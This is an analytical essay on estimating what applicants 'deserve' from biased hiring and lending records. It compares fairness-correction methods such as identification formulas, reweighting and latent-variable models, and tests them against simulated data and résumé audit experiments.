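The managers in this example never saw the test results, but their decisions could still be more unfair to deserving people who failed than to those who passed. People who pass may tend to be clearly deserving, while deserving people who fail may tend to be borderline, and prejudice usually does more harm in borderline cases.

At the third bank, for example, deserving applicants score 10 or 25 points above the cut-off if they have good repayment records, but only 5 points above it if they have poor ones. Suppose the officers take 7 points off every disadvantaged applicant's score and otherwise make no mistakes. Deserving disadvantaged applicants with good records still get loans, but those with poor records don't. So α is 0% at one value of Z and 100% at the other, even though the officers penalized everyone in the group equally.

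The formula then underestimates the share of people who deserve loans. For people with poor records, it gives 0% instead of the true 20%, because the officers approved no disadvantaged applicants with poor records. The applicants most harmed by the bias therefore appear not to have deserved loans. For people with good records, the formula gives 62.5% instead of 70%.

A constant refusal rate fits some kinds of discrimination better than others. If four in ten managers reject every application from the disadvantaged group, and applications reach managers at random, α is 40% for everyone in that group. If every manager instead demands a little more from disadvantaged applicants, α will usually be higher for the borderline applicants. An analyst therefore needs to know something about how the managers discriminate before choosing Z.

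### What the data can contradict

The assumptions have some consequences that an analyst can check. Zhang and colleagues list three:

- At each value of Z, the advantaged group's observed rate is at least as high as the disadvantaged group's.
- Within each group, the observed rate differs between the two values of Z.
- The difference has the same sign in both groups.

The first follows from the bounds. The others follow because μ01 − μ00 = (τ1 − τ0)(1 − α) and μ11 − μ10 = (τ1 − τ0)(1 − β), and both unfairness rates are below 100%. If passing the test raised the interview rate in one group and lowered it in the other, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

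The solution must also give possible rates. The third bank with the 7-point penalty passes all three checks, since its approval rates are 70% and 20% in the advantaged group and 70% and 0% in the disadvantaged group. But the formula gives 62.5% as the share of people with good records who are deserving, while the officers approved 70% of the disadvantaged people with good records. The officers must therefore have favoured some undeserving members of that group, which the assumptions exclude. Solving for α gives −12%, which is impossible for a rate.

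A milder failure may go undetected. Suppose the railway managers refused half of the deserving disadvantaged applicants who had failed the test and 30% of those who had passed. They would then have interviewed 150 disadvantaged applicants who had failed and 420 who had passed. These figures pass every check, but the formula returns 0.192 and 0.538 instead of 0.3 and 0.6. It also puts β at 31% instead of 20%, so the company would attribute too much of the gap to favouritism and too little to discrimination.

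### Varying the assumptions

Because the data cannot confirm the assumptions, Zhang and colleagues recommend seeing how much the results change when each one fails. For one-sided errors, let δ0 be the chance that an undeserving member of the disadvantaged group is favoured, and δ1 the chance that a deserving member of the advantaged group is refused. Once the analyst has chosen values for them,

τz = (μ0z − δ0)(μ11 − μ10) / [μ01(1 − μ10) − μ00(1 − μ11) − δ0(μ11 − μ10) − δ1(μ01 − μ00)].

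With δ0 = δ1 = 0, this is the earlier formula in another form. If the analyst wrongly keeps both at zero, the error in the estimated τz is approximately

δ0(1 − τz)/(1 − α) − δ1τz/(1 − β).

Suppose the true shares are 0.3 and 0.6 as before, but the managers also interview 5% of the undeserving disadvantaged applicants. That adds 35 interviews among people who failed the test and 20 among people who passed. The original formula now returns about 0.358 and 0.633. The approximation gives errors of 0.05 × 0.7/0.6 = 0.058 and 0.05 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.033, which match these results. (It is exact when only one of the two kinds of error occurs.)

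The true degree of unfairness rises from 0.145 to 0.159, because the 55 extra interviews are also undeserved, but the estimate of θ falls to 0.131, because the extra interviews narrow the gap between the groups. A manager who interviewed undeserving people from the disadvantaged group to hide discrimination would therefore improve the company's measured fairness while making more unfair decisions.

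If 5% of deserving advantaged applicants are refused instead, the formula returns 0.281 and 0.563. These errors are small, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the formula is robust to mild or moderate departures from one-sidedness, which is reasonable for errors of a few per cent. But when the clerk lost a quarter of the deserving applicants' files, δ1 was 0.2, because the managers then favoured a fifth of the advantaged people affected. With that value, the same four interview rates give 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.3 and 0.6.

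One-sidedness can also be dropped altogether. Mondal and Wang's bounds require only that Z does not affect the error rates, and that the two error rates in each group sum to at most 100%. Applied to each of the railway company's groups and then combined, these bounds put τ0 between 0 and 0.5, and τ1 between 0.43 and 1. People who passed are still more likely to deserve an interview than people who failed, but the company could not say whether most of those who failed were refused fairly.

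To allow for failures of the assumption about Z, the analyst specifies how much the chance of escaping unfairness depends on Z. In the example with refusal rates of 50% and 30%, deserving applicants had a 0.7 chance of an interview if they passed and 0.5 if they failed, a ratio of 1.4. Given that ratio, a corrected formula returns the true values, 0.3 and 0.6. In practice, nobody would know the ratio. A sensitivity analysis can show which ratios would change a conclusion, but someone familiar with the managers has to judge whether those ratios are likely.

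### Estimating the rates from a sample

Real files contain many characteristics, X, besides Z, so τ, α and β can vary with X. One could estimate the observed rates for each kind of applicant and put them into the formula, but in a small sample this may give an estimated probability above 1 or below 0. Zhang and colleagues instead use sieve maximum likelihood. They represent τ0, τ1, α and β as flexible curves that stay between 0 and 1, and choose the curves that make the recorded decisions most probable. They allow more complicated curves as the sample grows.

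The typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−p/(2p+d)), where n is the sample size, d is the number of characteristics in X, and p measures how smooth the true curves are. With p = 2, halving the error takes 8 times as much data if X has two characteristics and 256 times as much if it has twelve. So adding facts to V makes conditional independence more plausible if those facts are desert bases, but it can also make τ much harder to estimate.

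The estimate also becomes unstable when Z is a weak predictor. Suppose the true deserving shares were 0.43 and 0.47, with α and β unchanged. If chance raised the observed rate μ01 by one percentage point, the formula would return 0.35 and 0.39. In the original example, the same error changes the estimates only from 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.289 and 0.594.

A correction to the estimate of θ removes most of the effect of errors in the estimated curves. The correction makes it possible to calculate a confidence interval, provided the curves are smooth enough given the number of characteristics.

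### Reweighting towards a fair label

Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion chosen by the analyst, such as equal rates in both groups, and that the recorded labels are the closest to the true ones for a given amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Their method requires neither one-sided errors nor an auxiliary variable.

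This assumption implies that, if the two groups are the same size and the criterion is equal overall rates, bias divides the odds of a favourable decision by a constant k in the disadvantaged group and multiplies them by k in the advantaged group. The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). To undo the bias, one finds the k that makes the overall rates equal. In the railway company's records, k is about 1.92.

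| | S = 0, fail | S = 0, pass | S = 1, fail | S = 1, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed interview rate | 0.180 | 0.360 | 0.440 | 0.680 |
| Deserving share, with Z and one-sided errors | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| True rate, with the closest biased label | 0.297 | 0.519 | 0.290 | 0.525 |

Both corrections reproduce the observed rates exactly when the bias each assumes is added back, so the data cannot show which is right. They nearly agree about people who failed the test but differ by about 8 percentage points for people who passed. Refusing a fixed proportion of deserving people lowers the probability of an interview by a constant factor, whereas the closest biased label lowers the odds by a constant factor. Lower odds are perhaps a better description of a careful examiner with a slight prejudice, and lower probability of managers who discard applications.

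The closest-label assumption also determines how the correction is divided between the groups. If the disadvantaged group were a tenth of the applicants instead of half, the correction to its log-odds would be nine times as large as the correction to the advantaged group's. There is no obvious reason why real prejudice would follow this pattern.

In practice, Jiang and Nachum weight the records and leave the labels unchanged, partly because a court might regard changing labels as training on falsified data. With k = 1.92, disadvantaged applicants have a weight of 0.66 if they got an interview and 0.34 if they were refused. The weights are reversed for the advantaged group. The algorithm starts with equal weights, trains a model, measures how far the model's predictions depart from the criterion, adjusts the weights and trains again.

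In one test, researchers relabelled a random fifth of the training images of handwritten digits as "2". A model trained on these labels correctly classified 88.18% of the clean test images. Reweighting raised this to 96.16%, close to the 97.85% of a model trained on the true labels. But the researchers knew that a tenth of the digits were really 2s and used this as their criterion, whereas a bank doesn't know what share of each group deserves a loan.

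Zhang and colleagues question whether the closest-label assumption is enough to determine the true labels. It is enough when the criterion is equal rates in two groups, because only one value of k makes the rates equal. Their objection is stronger for criteria such as equal opportunity, which are defined in terms of the true labels.

### A hidden decision with equal rates

The model in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* allows recorded decisions to wrongly refuse deserving people and wrongly favour undeserving people in either group. In the paper's simulated data, the recorded decisions refused 20% of deserving people in the minority group and 10% in the majority, and favoured 10% of undeserving people in the minority and 40% in the majority. Because both kinds of error occur in both groups, it would be false to assume that either group's errors go in only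 one direction.

Instead of one-sidedness, the model relies on the hidden decision being unconditionally independent of S, and on the assumption that the recorded decision depends only on the hidden decision and S. This assumption is similar to the one about Z but applies to every nonsensitive characteristic, so no such recorded fact about a person, such as their occupation or city, may affect how unfairly they are treated.

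Even these assumptions do not produce a unique answer. For the railway company, the model has nine unknowns: the overall share of fair favourable decisions, four probabilities of passing the test and four of getting an interview. The records supply only six independent facts about test results and interviews within the two groups. In addition, swapping the hidden 0s and 1s fits the data equally well but reverses every prediction.

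The designers deal with this through the starting point of their algorithm, expectation–maximisation. The algorithm alternates between calculating how probable each hidden decision is and updating the model to match those probabilities, and its result can depend on where it starts. They first set the hidden decision equal to the recorded one, because they think a fair decision should stay as close to the record as fairness allows. This is sensible if the officers were mostly right, but it is a poor starting point if they refused most of the deserving people in one group.

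### Supplying the bias directly

*ProbLog4Fairness* describes a method in which the user states how the bias works by writing rules in ProbLog, a programming language whose rules can hold with a certain probability. For example, a rule can state that 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan are refused because of bias. A full description of biased labels has four probabilities, one for wrong refusals and one for wrong approvals in each of the two groups. A neural network predicts the unbiased decision, the rules turn that prediction into a biased one, and training adjusts the network until the biased predictions match the records.

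If the four probabilities are known, neither Z nor conditional independence is necessary. The railway company could divide the disadvantaged group's interview rates of 0.18 and 0.36 by 1 − α = 0.6 to get 0.3 and 0.6 from that group alone. But if training must also learn the probabilities, many combinations of network and bias fit equally well, and the researchers exclude this case.

When nobody knows the bias probabilities, they suggest estimating them from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. By their calculation, estimating α to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 184 disadvantaged people whose unbiased label is favourable. At the railway company, that would mean reassessing about 400 disadvantaged applicants. Even then, the estimate of α might be 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the estimated deserving share among people who had passed could be anywhere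 from 0.51 to 0.72. In their simulations, small errors in the bias probabilities barely reduced accuracy, but that is less reassuring for a company that wants to know how many deserving people it refused.

Another test of the method used records of 856 students. Earlier researchers had primed people to be biased against boys and then asked them to predict which students would pass an exam. The actual results served as the unbiased labels. A program that assumed no wrong favourable predictions did better than one that used all four probabilities. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, so the estimated rates of wrong favourable predictions may have been inaccurate. This gives some practical support for assuming one-sided errors, since a slightly false assumption can do less harm than a badly estimated rate.

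A school can look up exam results, but an unbiased sample of deserved decisions would have to come from people who reassess applicants and decide what each one deserves. If a panel did this for 400 applicants, the method would extend the panel's idea of desert, including any mistakes in it, to the other applicants.

### Using a fairness constraint or fewer features

Sometimes a developer can correct biased labels without estimating the bias. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider records that mark a fixed proportion of deserving disadvantaged people as undeserving, with no other labelling errors. Suppose the best possible rule would accept a set of disadvantaged applicants, 80% of whom are deserving. If 40% of the deserving ones are wrongly marked as undeserving, only 48% of the set have favourable records, so a model trained to match the records would refuse the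 whole set.

They prove that requiring equal opportunity can restore the best rule, even though equal opportunity treats the recorded decisions as correct. This works because the disadvantaged people with favourable records are a random sample of all deserving disadvantaged people, so a rule accepts the same share of both groups. The ratio r in the identification formula also relies on this random sampling.

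The proof also requires the best rule to accept the same share of each group and to make mistakes equally often in both. The labels must not be too noisy, and the advantaged group must be large enough. Preferential treatment would undermine the result. At the railway company, 220 of the 1,120 advantaged applicants who got interviews did not deserve them, so the 1,120 are not a sample of the deserving. Blum and Stangl also recover only a rule for accepting or refusing people, not each person's probability of being deserving.

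Isley and colleagues criticise reweighting and similar corrections for relying on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels. Their alternative is to limit what the model can see. They measure a model's bias by how much its average score changes when the same application is altered to look like a man's instead of a woman's. If the bias in the labels depends only on gender, a model that learns it adds

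(difference in label bias between men and women) × (change in the predicted probability that the applicant is a man).

For numerical summaries of the full applications, that probability changed by 91.2 percentage points. The bias in the labels added 2.5 points to men's scores and subtracted 2.5 from women's, so it shifted the gap between the model's scores for the two versions by about 5 × 0.912 = 4.6 points in the man's favour, on a scale from 4 to 20. A developer who doesn't know the size of the label bias can still reduce its effect on the model's scores by using only features that reveal little about gender.

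Restricting a model's features requires no estimate of how biased the admissions officers were, but the features must include all the relevant facts. Even when Isley and colleagues trained a model on the original scores, it scored the female version of an application 0.67 points higher. They suggest that the summaries left out some relevant facts associated with gender, and that the model used gender as a substitute for them. Developers must therefore choose criteria that are complete as well as relevant, which takes much the same judgement as deciding what belongs in V.

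## Tests on simulated data and job applications, and what they measure

Nobody can check whether an estimate of what real applicants deserve is correct. In a simulation, researchers generate the desert decisions themselves, hide them from the estimation method, and use them to score its results. Zhang and colleagues tested their method this way before applying it to the callbacks from the 2004 résumé experiment.

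### The simulation

Each simulated person has two nonsensitive characteristics, X1 and X2, which are random numbers between 0 and 1. These influence the person's group, S, and the auxiliary variable, Z. The program draws Y* with a probability that depends on X1, X2 and Z but not on S, so conditional independence holds. It then produces the observed decision, Y, by reversing some of the Y* values at rates that do not depend on Z.

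The simulated unfairness is severe. When X1 and X2 are both 0.5, for example, the program refuses 43% of deserving people in the disadvantaged group and favours 43% of undeserving people in the advantaged group. About 22% of all decisions about people with these values are unfair.

A further setting, δ, controls how often the simulated decisions violate the assumption that errors go in only one direction. It is both the chance that the program favours an undeserving person in the disadvantaged group and the chance that it refuses a deserving person in the advantaged group. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of δ and sample size (2,000 or 4,000 records).

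They compared the estimated desert decision rule with four methods that start from the observed decisions. The AUC for Y* measures how well a method ranks deserving people above undeserving ones, and the AUC for Y measures how well it predicts the observed decisions. These are the results with 2,000 records:

| Method | AUC for Y*, δ = 0 | AUC for Y, δ = 0 | AUC for Y*, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
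| Desert decision rule | 0.803 | 0.603 | 0.776 |
| Reweighting (Jiang and Nachum) | 0.789 | 0.671 | 0.767 |
| Predicting Y without S | 0.757 | 0.624 | 0.744 |
| Predicting Y with no average causal effect of S | 0.724 | 0.622 | 0.706 |
| Predicting Y without constraints | 0.604 | 0.768 | 0.610 |

(The published table labels two columns of results for Y "MLC", the abbreviation for the method with no average causal effect. The first of these, which contains 0.768, must belong to the unconstrained predictor, because the text reports that this predictor did best on Y.)

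The desert decision rule is the best of the five at predicting Y* and the worst at predicting Y. However, most of its advantage over the unconstrained predictor comes from leaving out S, which raises the AUC for Y* from 0.604 to 0.757. Modelling the unfairness adds another 0.046. Reweighting comes within 0.014 of the desert decision rule without using an auxiliary variable. The simulation therefore supports changing the target more strongly than it supports this method of predicting the new target.

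Outside a simulation, a developer could calculate only the AUC for Y, and the desert decision rule ranks last on that measure. In another simulated example, three of the methods that predict Y predicted Y* worse than guessing would, and a developer could not have learned this from the recorded decisions.

### When the assumption about errors is false

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a 95% confidence interval for the degree of unfairness, θ, in each simulation. If the method works, about 95% of these intervals should contain the true value.

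| Records | δ = 0 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95.4% | 93.8% | 85.1% |
| 4,000 | 96.1% | 91.4% | 83.6% |

When errors go in both directions, doubling the data makes the intervals less reliable, because they narrow around an estimate that is still wrong. An employer with a very large dataset could therefore report a precise but wrong degree of unfairness.

The AUC for Y* falls less, from 0.803 to 0.776 when δ is 0.1. AUC depends only on the order of people's scores, so halving everyone's probability of being deserving would not change it. An employer who wants to rank applicants can tolerate more error than one who wants to know how many deserving people the firm refused.

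Like the proofs about τ, these results do not depend on whether Y* represents what people deserve, because Y* in the simulation is only a column of zeros and ones.

### The résumé experiment

The real data come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They used Massachusetts birth records to find first names much more common among Black babies than White babies, or the reverse, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as Black.

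They adapted the résumés of real job seekers and sorted them into higher and lower quality. Most employers received two résumés of each quality, one of which was randomly chosen to have a Black-sounding name. Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 235 led to callbacks (9.65%), compared with 157 of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names (6.45%). On average, a White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of work experience did.

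### Half the gap

Zhang and colleagues estimate that θ was 0.0161 in this experiment (95% confidence interval 0.0085 to 0.0236), meaning that about 1.6% of the employers' decisions were unfair. This is almost exactly half the 3.20-point gap in callback rates.

As in the railway example, τ cancels out when errors go in only one direction and the two groups are the same size at every value of V. Here the researchers assigned names at random in equal numbers, so θ is about half the raw gap, 0.0320/2 = 0.0160, regardless of what the applicants deserved. Halving the raw gap's confidence interval of 0.0168 to 0.0473 gives 0.0084 to 0.0237, almost identical to the published interval for θ.

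Counting callbacks gives the same result. White-named applicants received 235 callbacks and Black-named applicants received 157, a difference of 78. If 157 people in each group deserved a callback, employers gave 78 white-named applicants preferential treatment. If 235 in each group deserved one, employers unfairly refused 78 Black-named applicants. Either way, 78 of the 4,870 decisions were unfair.

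But 78 is a net figure. Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted how many employers favoured each kind of name. White-named applicants received 130 more callbacks in total at 111 advertisements, and Black-named applicants received 52 more at 46 others. If errors are one-sided, as assumed, none of those 52 was unfair. That may well be true, because résumés sent to the same employer differed in more than the name. But if all the extra callbacks in both directions were unfair, θ would be 182/4,870, or 3.7%.

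### Larger experiments

Two more recent experiments were much larger. In one, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted 24% of applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Under the same assumptions as before, θ would be about 0.0105.

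θ can hide how much discrimination deserving people face, as its definition implies. If the whole gap was discrimination, employers in the 2004 experiment refused 33% of the deserving Black-named applicants (3.20/9.65). The same calculation gives about 8% for the large companies. The degree of unfairness is about a third lower in the later experiment, but a deserving Black-named applicant's chance of refusal is only a quarter as high.

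The experiments covered different employers, so the difference does not prove that discrimination declined. Even among their 108 companies, Kline and colleagues found large differences, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that applicants with Black names lost. The used-car retailer AutoNation contacted presumed white applicants 43% more often than presumed Black applicants in the 2019–2021 experiment, according to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*.

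For race, these results give some support to the assumption of one-sided errors. Kline and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that every company either favoured white names or treated both kinds of name equally. For sex, the assumption looks false, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Men and women were equally likely to hear from employers on average, so the calculation, which halves the average gap, would find no unfairness even though many employers were discriminating.

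In the other experiment, reported in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below White men's in management jobs, but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative jobs. Half the gap is about 2.6 points in management jobs and 0.9 in office and administrative jobs, so an average across the labour market would describe neither well.

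### What the model adds

Calculating θ requires only the callback rates. The auxiliary variable and the estimated curves make it possible to divide the unfair decisions into discrimination and preferential treatment, identify which applicants faced more discrimination, and produce a rule for predicting who deserves a callback.

Zhang and colleagues used résumé quality as the auxiliary variable, along with twelve other characteristics, including experience, education, skills, city and occupation. Their estimates of β, the chance that an employer favours an undeserving White-named applicant, are close to zero for almost everyone. They conclude that most of the unfairness was discrimination against Black applicants.

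The raw callback rates give a reason for caution.

| | Lower quality | Higher quality | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 27% |
| Black-sounding names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 8% |

If discrimination removes a fixed proportion of deserved callbacks, higher quality should raise the callback rate for Black-named applicants by at least as large a percentage as the rate for White-named applicants. In fact, it raised the rate for Black-named applicants by a much smaller percentage. Putting these four rates into the identification formula, without using any other characteristics, gives α = 73% and β = −19%, but a rate cannot be negative.

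Chance could explain this, since the 8% increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero and about 14 more callbacks for higher-quality résumés with Black-sounding names would have removed the problem. Accounting for the other characteristics might also change the result. However, Bertrand and Mullainathan found a similar pattern when they ranked résumés by predicted callbacks instead of their own judgement of quality. Zhang and colleagues' estimation method keeps β between 0 and 1, so some of their near-zero estimates may have been negative without that limit.

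The estimates of α, the chance that an employer refuses a deserving Black-named applicant, vary more. Most are near zero, but roughly 100 to 200 applicants have estimates clustered around 0.6, and almost all of them applied for jobs as sales representatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these jobs leave more room for discrimination because they involve a lot of customer contact.

Other evidence on this explanation is mixed. Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in sectors where jobs require more social interaction. But in the original data, Bertrand and Mullainathan found no statistically significant difference in the gap across their six occupational categories, including sales representatives. They also found no larger gap where advertisements asked for communication skills. The cluster comes from a flexible model fitted to only 392 callbacks, so it is better treated as a hypothesis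 to test in another experiment than as an established fact.

The cluster also cannot explain much of the overall unfairness. The model calculates α from the résumé's contents, so about half of these 100 to 200 applicants would have had White-sounding names. If a fifth of the other half deserved callbacks, an α of 0.6 would mean 6 to 12 unfair refusals, out of about 78 unfair decisions in total.

### Choosing 392 applicants

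Zhang and colleagues then used each method to choose as many applicants as the employers had called back. The unconstrained predictor rejected 39% of the applicants chosen by the desert decision rule, including 65% of those with Black-sounding names. One can also estimate from the published proportions how many applicants of each kind each method chose.

| Chosen by | Black-sounding names | White-sounding names |
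|---|---|---|
| Employers | 157 | 235 |
| Unconstrained predictor | 85 | 306 |
| Reweighting | 145 | 247 |
| No average causal effect of S | 147 | 245 |
| Predictor without S | 186 | 206 |
| Desert decision rule | 202 | 190 |

The unconstrained predictor makes the employers' bias considerably worse, as the most accurate rule did at the first bank. Leaving out the name removes most of the gap. The desert decision rule chooses nearly equal numbers from each group, but any rule that uses only the contents of the résumés should do so, because the researchers assigned the names at random. Even a rule that preferred applicants without computer skills would choose similar numbers.

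Zhang and colleagues say that the other methods may overlook many deserving Black applicants. This is true if their own rule identifies the deserving applicants, but the comparison shows only that the methods disagree. The predictor without S rejected 34% of the Black-named applicants that the desert decision rule chose, even though both rules ignore the name, and nobody knows which rule chose the more deserving people.

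### Few interviews, or few deserving applicants?

The assumption of one-sided errors implies that every deserving applicant with a White-sounding name received a callback. Only 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names received one, so at most 9.65% of applicants can have deserved one. More than 90% would then be undeserving, even though the researchers chose each résumé to fit the job and about 70% of the résumés listed a college degree.

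A simpler explanation is that employers offered few interviews. For 83% of the advertisements, none of the fictitious applicants heard back. Some of those employers may have already found someone, or received more good applications than they had time to read. Under the assumption, all these refusals of White-named applicants count as evidence that those applicants did not deserve an interview.

This can make desert depend on the state of the economy. Callback rates and the number of new advertisements fell after 11 September 2001, so an applicant with the same résumé would have been less likely to deserve a callback in October than in August. The characteristics in the model include the city but not the date. Employers called back 11.6% of White-named applicants in Boston and 8.1% in Chicago, so more people can deserve a callback in Boston.

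If people deserve a callback only when they are better than their rivals, V would have to include the strength of the competition, which the researchers could not observe. Suppose instead that a quarter of the applicants in each group deserved a callback, and that employers called back only deserving people. Then 15% of all White-named applicants and 19% of all Black-named applicants deserved a callback but did not get one, and θ would be about 0.17 instead of 0.016. Most of those refusals would have nothing to do with race, so 0.17 would be a poor measure of discrimination. But 0.016 measures discrimination well only because it leaves out most of the people who did not get what they deserved.

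### A label that employers could not see

Résumé quality must predict what applicants deserve without affecting how unfairly employers treat them. Zhang and colleagues argue that it meets this requirement because the researchers assigned the "high quality" label themselves and it did not appear on the résumé, so employers could not respond to it.

The researchers based the label on the résumé's contents, such as experience, gaps in employment and skills, and then added further features to the better résumés. If the model already includes everything relevant in the résumé, the label adds no information about what the applicant deserves, and the identification formula fails. If the model omits something relevant, the label can still predict desert, but employers could see the omitted feature and respond to it.

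One such feature was an e-mail address, which is missing from the list of characteristics in the model. About 92% of the higher-quality résumés had one, compared with 3% of the lower-quality ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that an e-mail address raised the chance of a callback by about 3 percentage points for White-named applicants and not at all for Black-named ones, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

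Employers could respond to an omitted feature without violating the assumption if they used it to judge who is deserving and then refused the same proportion of deserving Black-named applicants at both levels of quality. But that would be a fact about how employers discriminate, and it does not follow from the label being invisible. An e-mail address is also an odd basis for estimating desert. The researchers had registered free accounts with services such as Yahoo and Hotmail, and having such an account does little to make a person deserve an interview.

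Braun and colleagues provide better evidence on credentials, because they controlled the whole résumé and assigned credentials at random. Their "low-discretion" jobs are ones where employers can rely more on verifiable criteria and less on personal judgement. In these jobs, a sales internship, or programming and data-analysis skills together, narrowed the callback gap between White men and other applicants by about 4 percentage points. The same credentials did not narrow the gap in jobs that rely more on judgement. An assumption about how credentials affect unfairness may therefore suit one job and not another.

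### The employer's favourite school

Suppose an employer prefers applicants from the school he attended, though where someone studied has no bearing on the work. Half of the applicants in each group went there. Without group bias, he would call back 60% of applicants from that school and 20% of the others, whatever their ability. But he discards half of the applications he would otherwise have accepted from the disadvantaged group. In each group, 40% of applicants are good at the job, whichever school they attended, and this is what makes someone deserve a callback.

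| Applicants (100 in each row) | Callbacks | Deserving, according to the formula | Actually deserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, his school | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| S = 1, other schools | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| S = 0, his school | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| S = 0, other schools | 10 | 20 | 40 |

With the school as the auxiliary variable, the data pass every check, and the formula gives the correct result that he discards half of the disadvantaged group's successful applications. By the same formula, people from his school are three times as likely as others to be deserving. The estimated degree of unfairness is 0.10, because 40 of his 400 decisions came from group bias. But about 184 of his decisions differed from what the applicants deserved.

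The method's assumptions hold for the decisions the employer would have made without group bias, but not for the decisions people deserve. The method assumes one-sided errors, which rules out refusing deserving advantaged applicants, yet he refuses many of them because they went to other schools. The recorded callbacks are the same whether Y* stands for his decisions without group bias or for the decisions people deserve. If he made his preference for applicants from his own school company policy and announced it, those applicants might be entitled to a callback, but they still would not deserve one.

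Using many employers helps with preferences like this one, because different employers favour different schools, but it doesn't help with preferences that employers share. In the résumé experiment, the researchers assigned home addresses at random, and employers preferred applicants from richer and better-educated neighbourhoods. The model does not include address as a characteristic. If an employer called back a Black-named applicant because of her address, she counts as deserving under the assumption of one-sided errors.

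Some of the employers' other preferences were strange. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that listing computer skills slightly lowered an applicant's chance of a callback, while a gap in employment slightly raised it. These results may be due to chance or to something else on the résumés. But the model includes both features, so a rule estimated from these callbacks could easily count computer skills against people, and such a rule would be hard to defend as an account of what they deserve.

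If the assumptions hold, the recovered variable is therefore best understood as the employers' own standard with the group bias removed. Their standard may also be close to desert where employers care about good work and can recognise it, but this has to be shown separately for each kind of job.

### Is desert unverifiable?

Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that desert cannot be verified by arguing that the idea can deepen our understanding of fairness and lead to useful statistical methods.

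In its weak form, the objection is only that nobody observes Y*. Many legitimate quantities are also unobserved. For example, researchers who study misreporting in surveys do not observe who received food stamps, but they can still estimate how many people did. The strong form is that no possible observation would reveal Y*. An official file could show whether someone received food stamps, but a complete record of an applicant's life would still leave open which parts of it made her deserve a job.

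Desert is still a meaningful idea. When a student complains that her essay deserved a better mark, a second teacher can read it, compare it with others and give reasons for raising the mark or leaving it alone. The teachers may disagree, but they are not guessing. Experienced people could judge job applicants in a similar way, by reading their files without names and explaining their judgements. The callback data record only the employers' decisions, not judgements about what anyone deserves.

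The résumé study supports the method's usefulness less than it seems to, because its most secure result does not need the method. Anyone who accepts the assumptions can find θ by halving the gap in callback rates, and the gap is good evidence of discrimination even if the assumptions are false. The results that do need the method, such as the desert decision rule and the estimates of α and β, depend on résumé quality being a suitable auxiliary variable. Zhang and colleagues report that mild or moderate failures of their assumptions change the estimated decisions and θ relatively little, while severe failures can change them substantially. We cannot determine from the analysis how badly the assumptions fail, or whether the employers' standard was a good one.

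### Fairness as a property of whole systems

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) objects more broadly to judging fairness by statistics, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have little bearing on harm or justice. On this view, fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, the people it judges and the society around them. Narayanan co-wrote the 2023 textbook that brought desert into the literature on algorithms.

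One of Narayanan's examples is hiring software that scores recorded video interviews. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate, one such tool gave the same video a much higher score. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts good work. Even if such a tool scored every group equally, he thinks it would harm candidates by making them perform for a machine and guess what will raise their scores. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work.

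Desert explains part of what is wrong in this example. A bookshelf does not make anyone deserve a job, so a tool that rewards bookshelves is unfair even if it treats every group alike. Statistical parity would not detect this problem, and neither would an estimate of Y* based on the tool's past decisions, because the preference for bookshelves would become part of the estimated standard. No version of Y* measures whether the process humiliated an applicant or whether she could appeal, and someone who deserves refusal can still have a legitimate complaint about how the employer reached the decision.

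Narayanan also cites research on Kentucky, where judges began using a tool that predicts defendants' risk. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within each county, the two groups benefited about equally. The difference came from how judges used the scores, not from the scores themselves, so a perfect estimate of what each defendant deserved would not have prevented it.

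Statistics can still reveal injustice, however, and "category error" is too strong if it means that they can't. The résumé experiment measured the result of each employer's whole process for choosing whom to call, and the gap it found was a wrong done to applicants. Narayanan accepts that fairness statistics can help diagnose a discriminatory system. His objection is much stronger when people treat them as the definition of fairness, or as a target that a developer can meet by adjusting a model.

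His approach also suggests other remedies. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that contacted applicants from a central office, and Braun and colleagues found smaller gaps in occupations whose advertisements more often mentioned tests, certificates or background checks. These comparisons do not prove that changing the hiring process would reduce discrimination, since such employers and jobs differ in other ways. But a company could try centralizing contact or adding such checks, then measure the callback gap, without first estimating what each applicant deserves.
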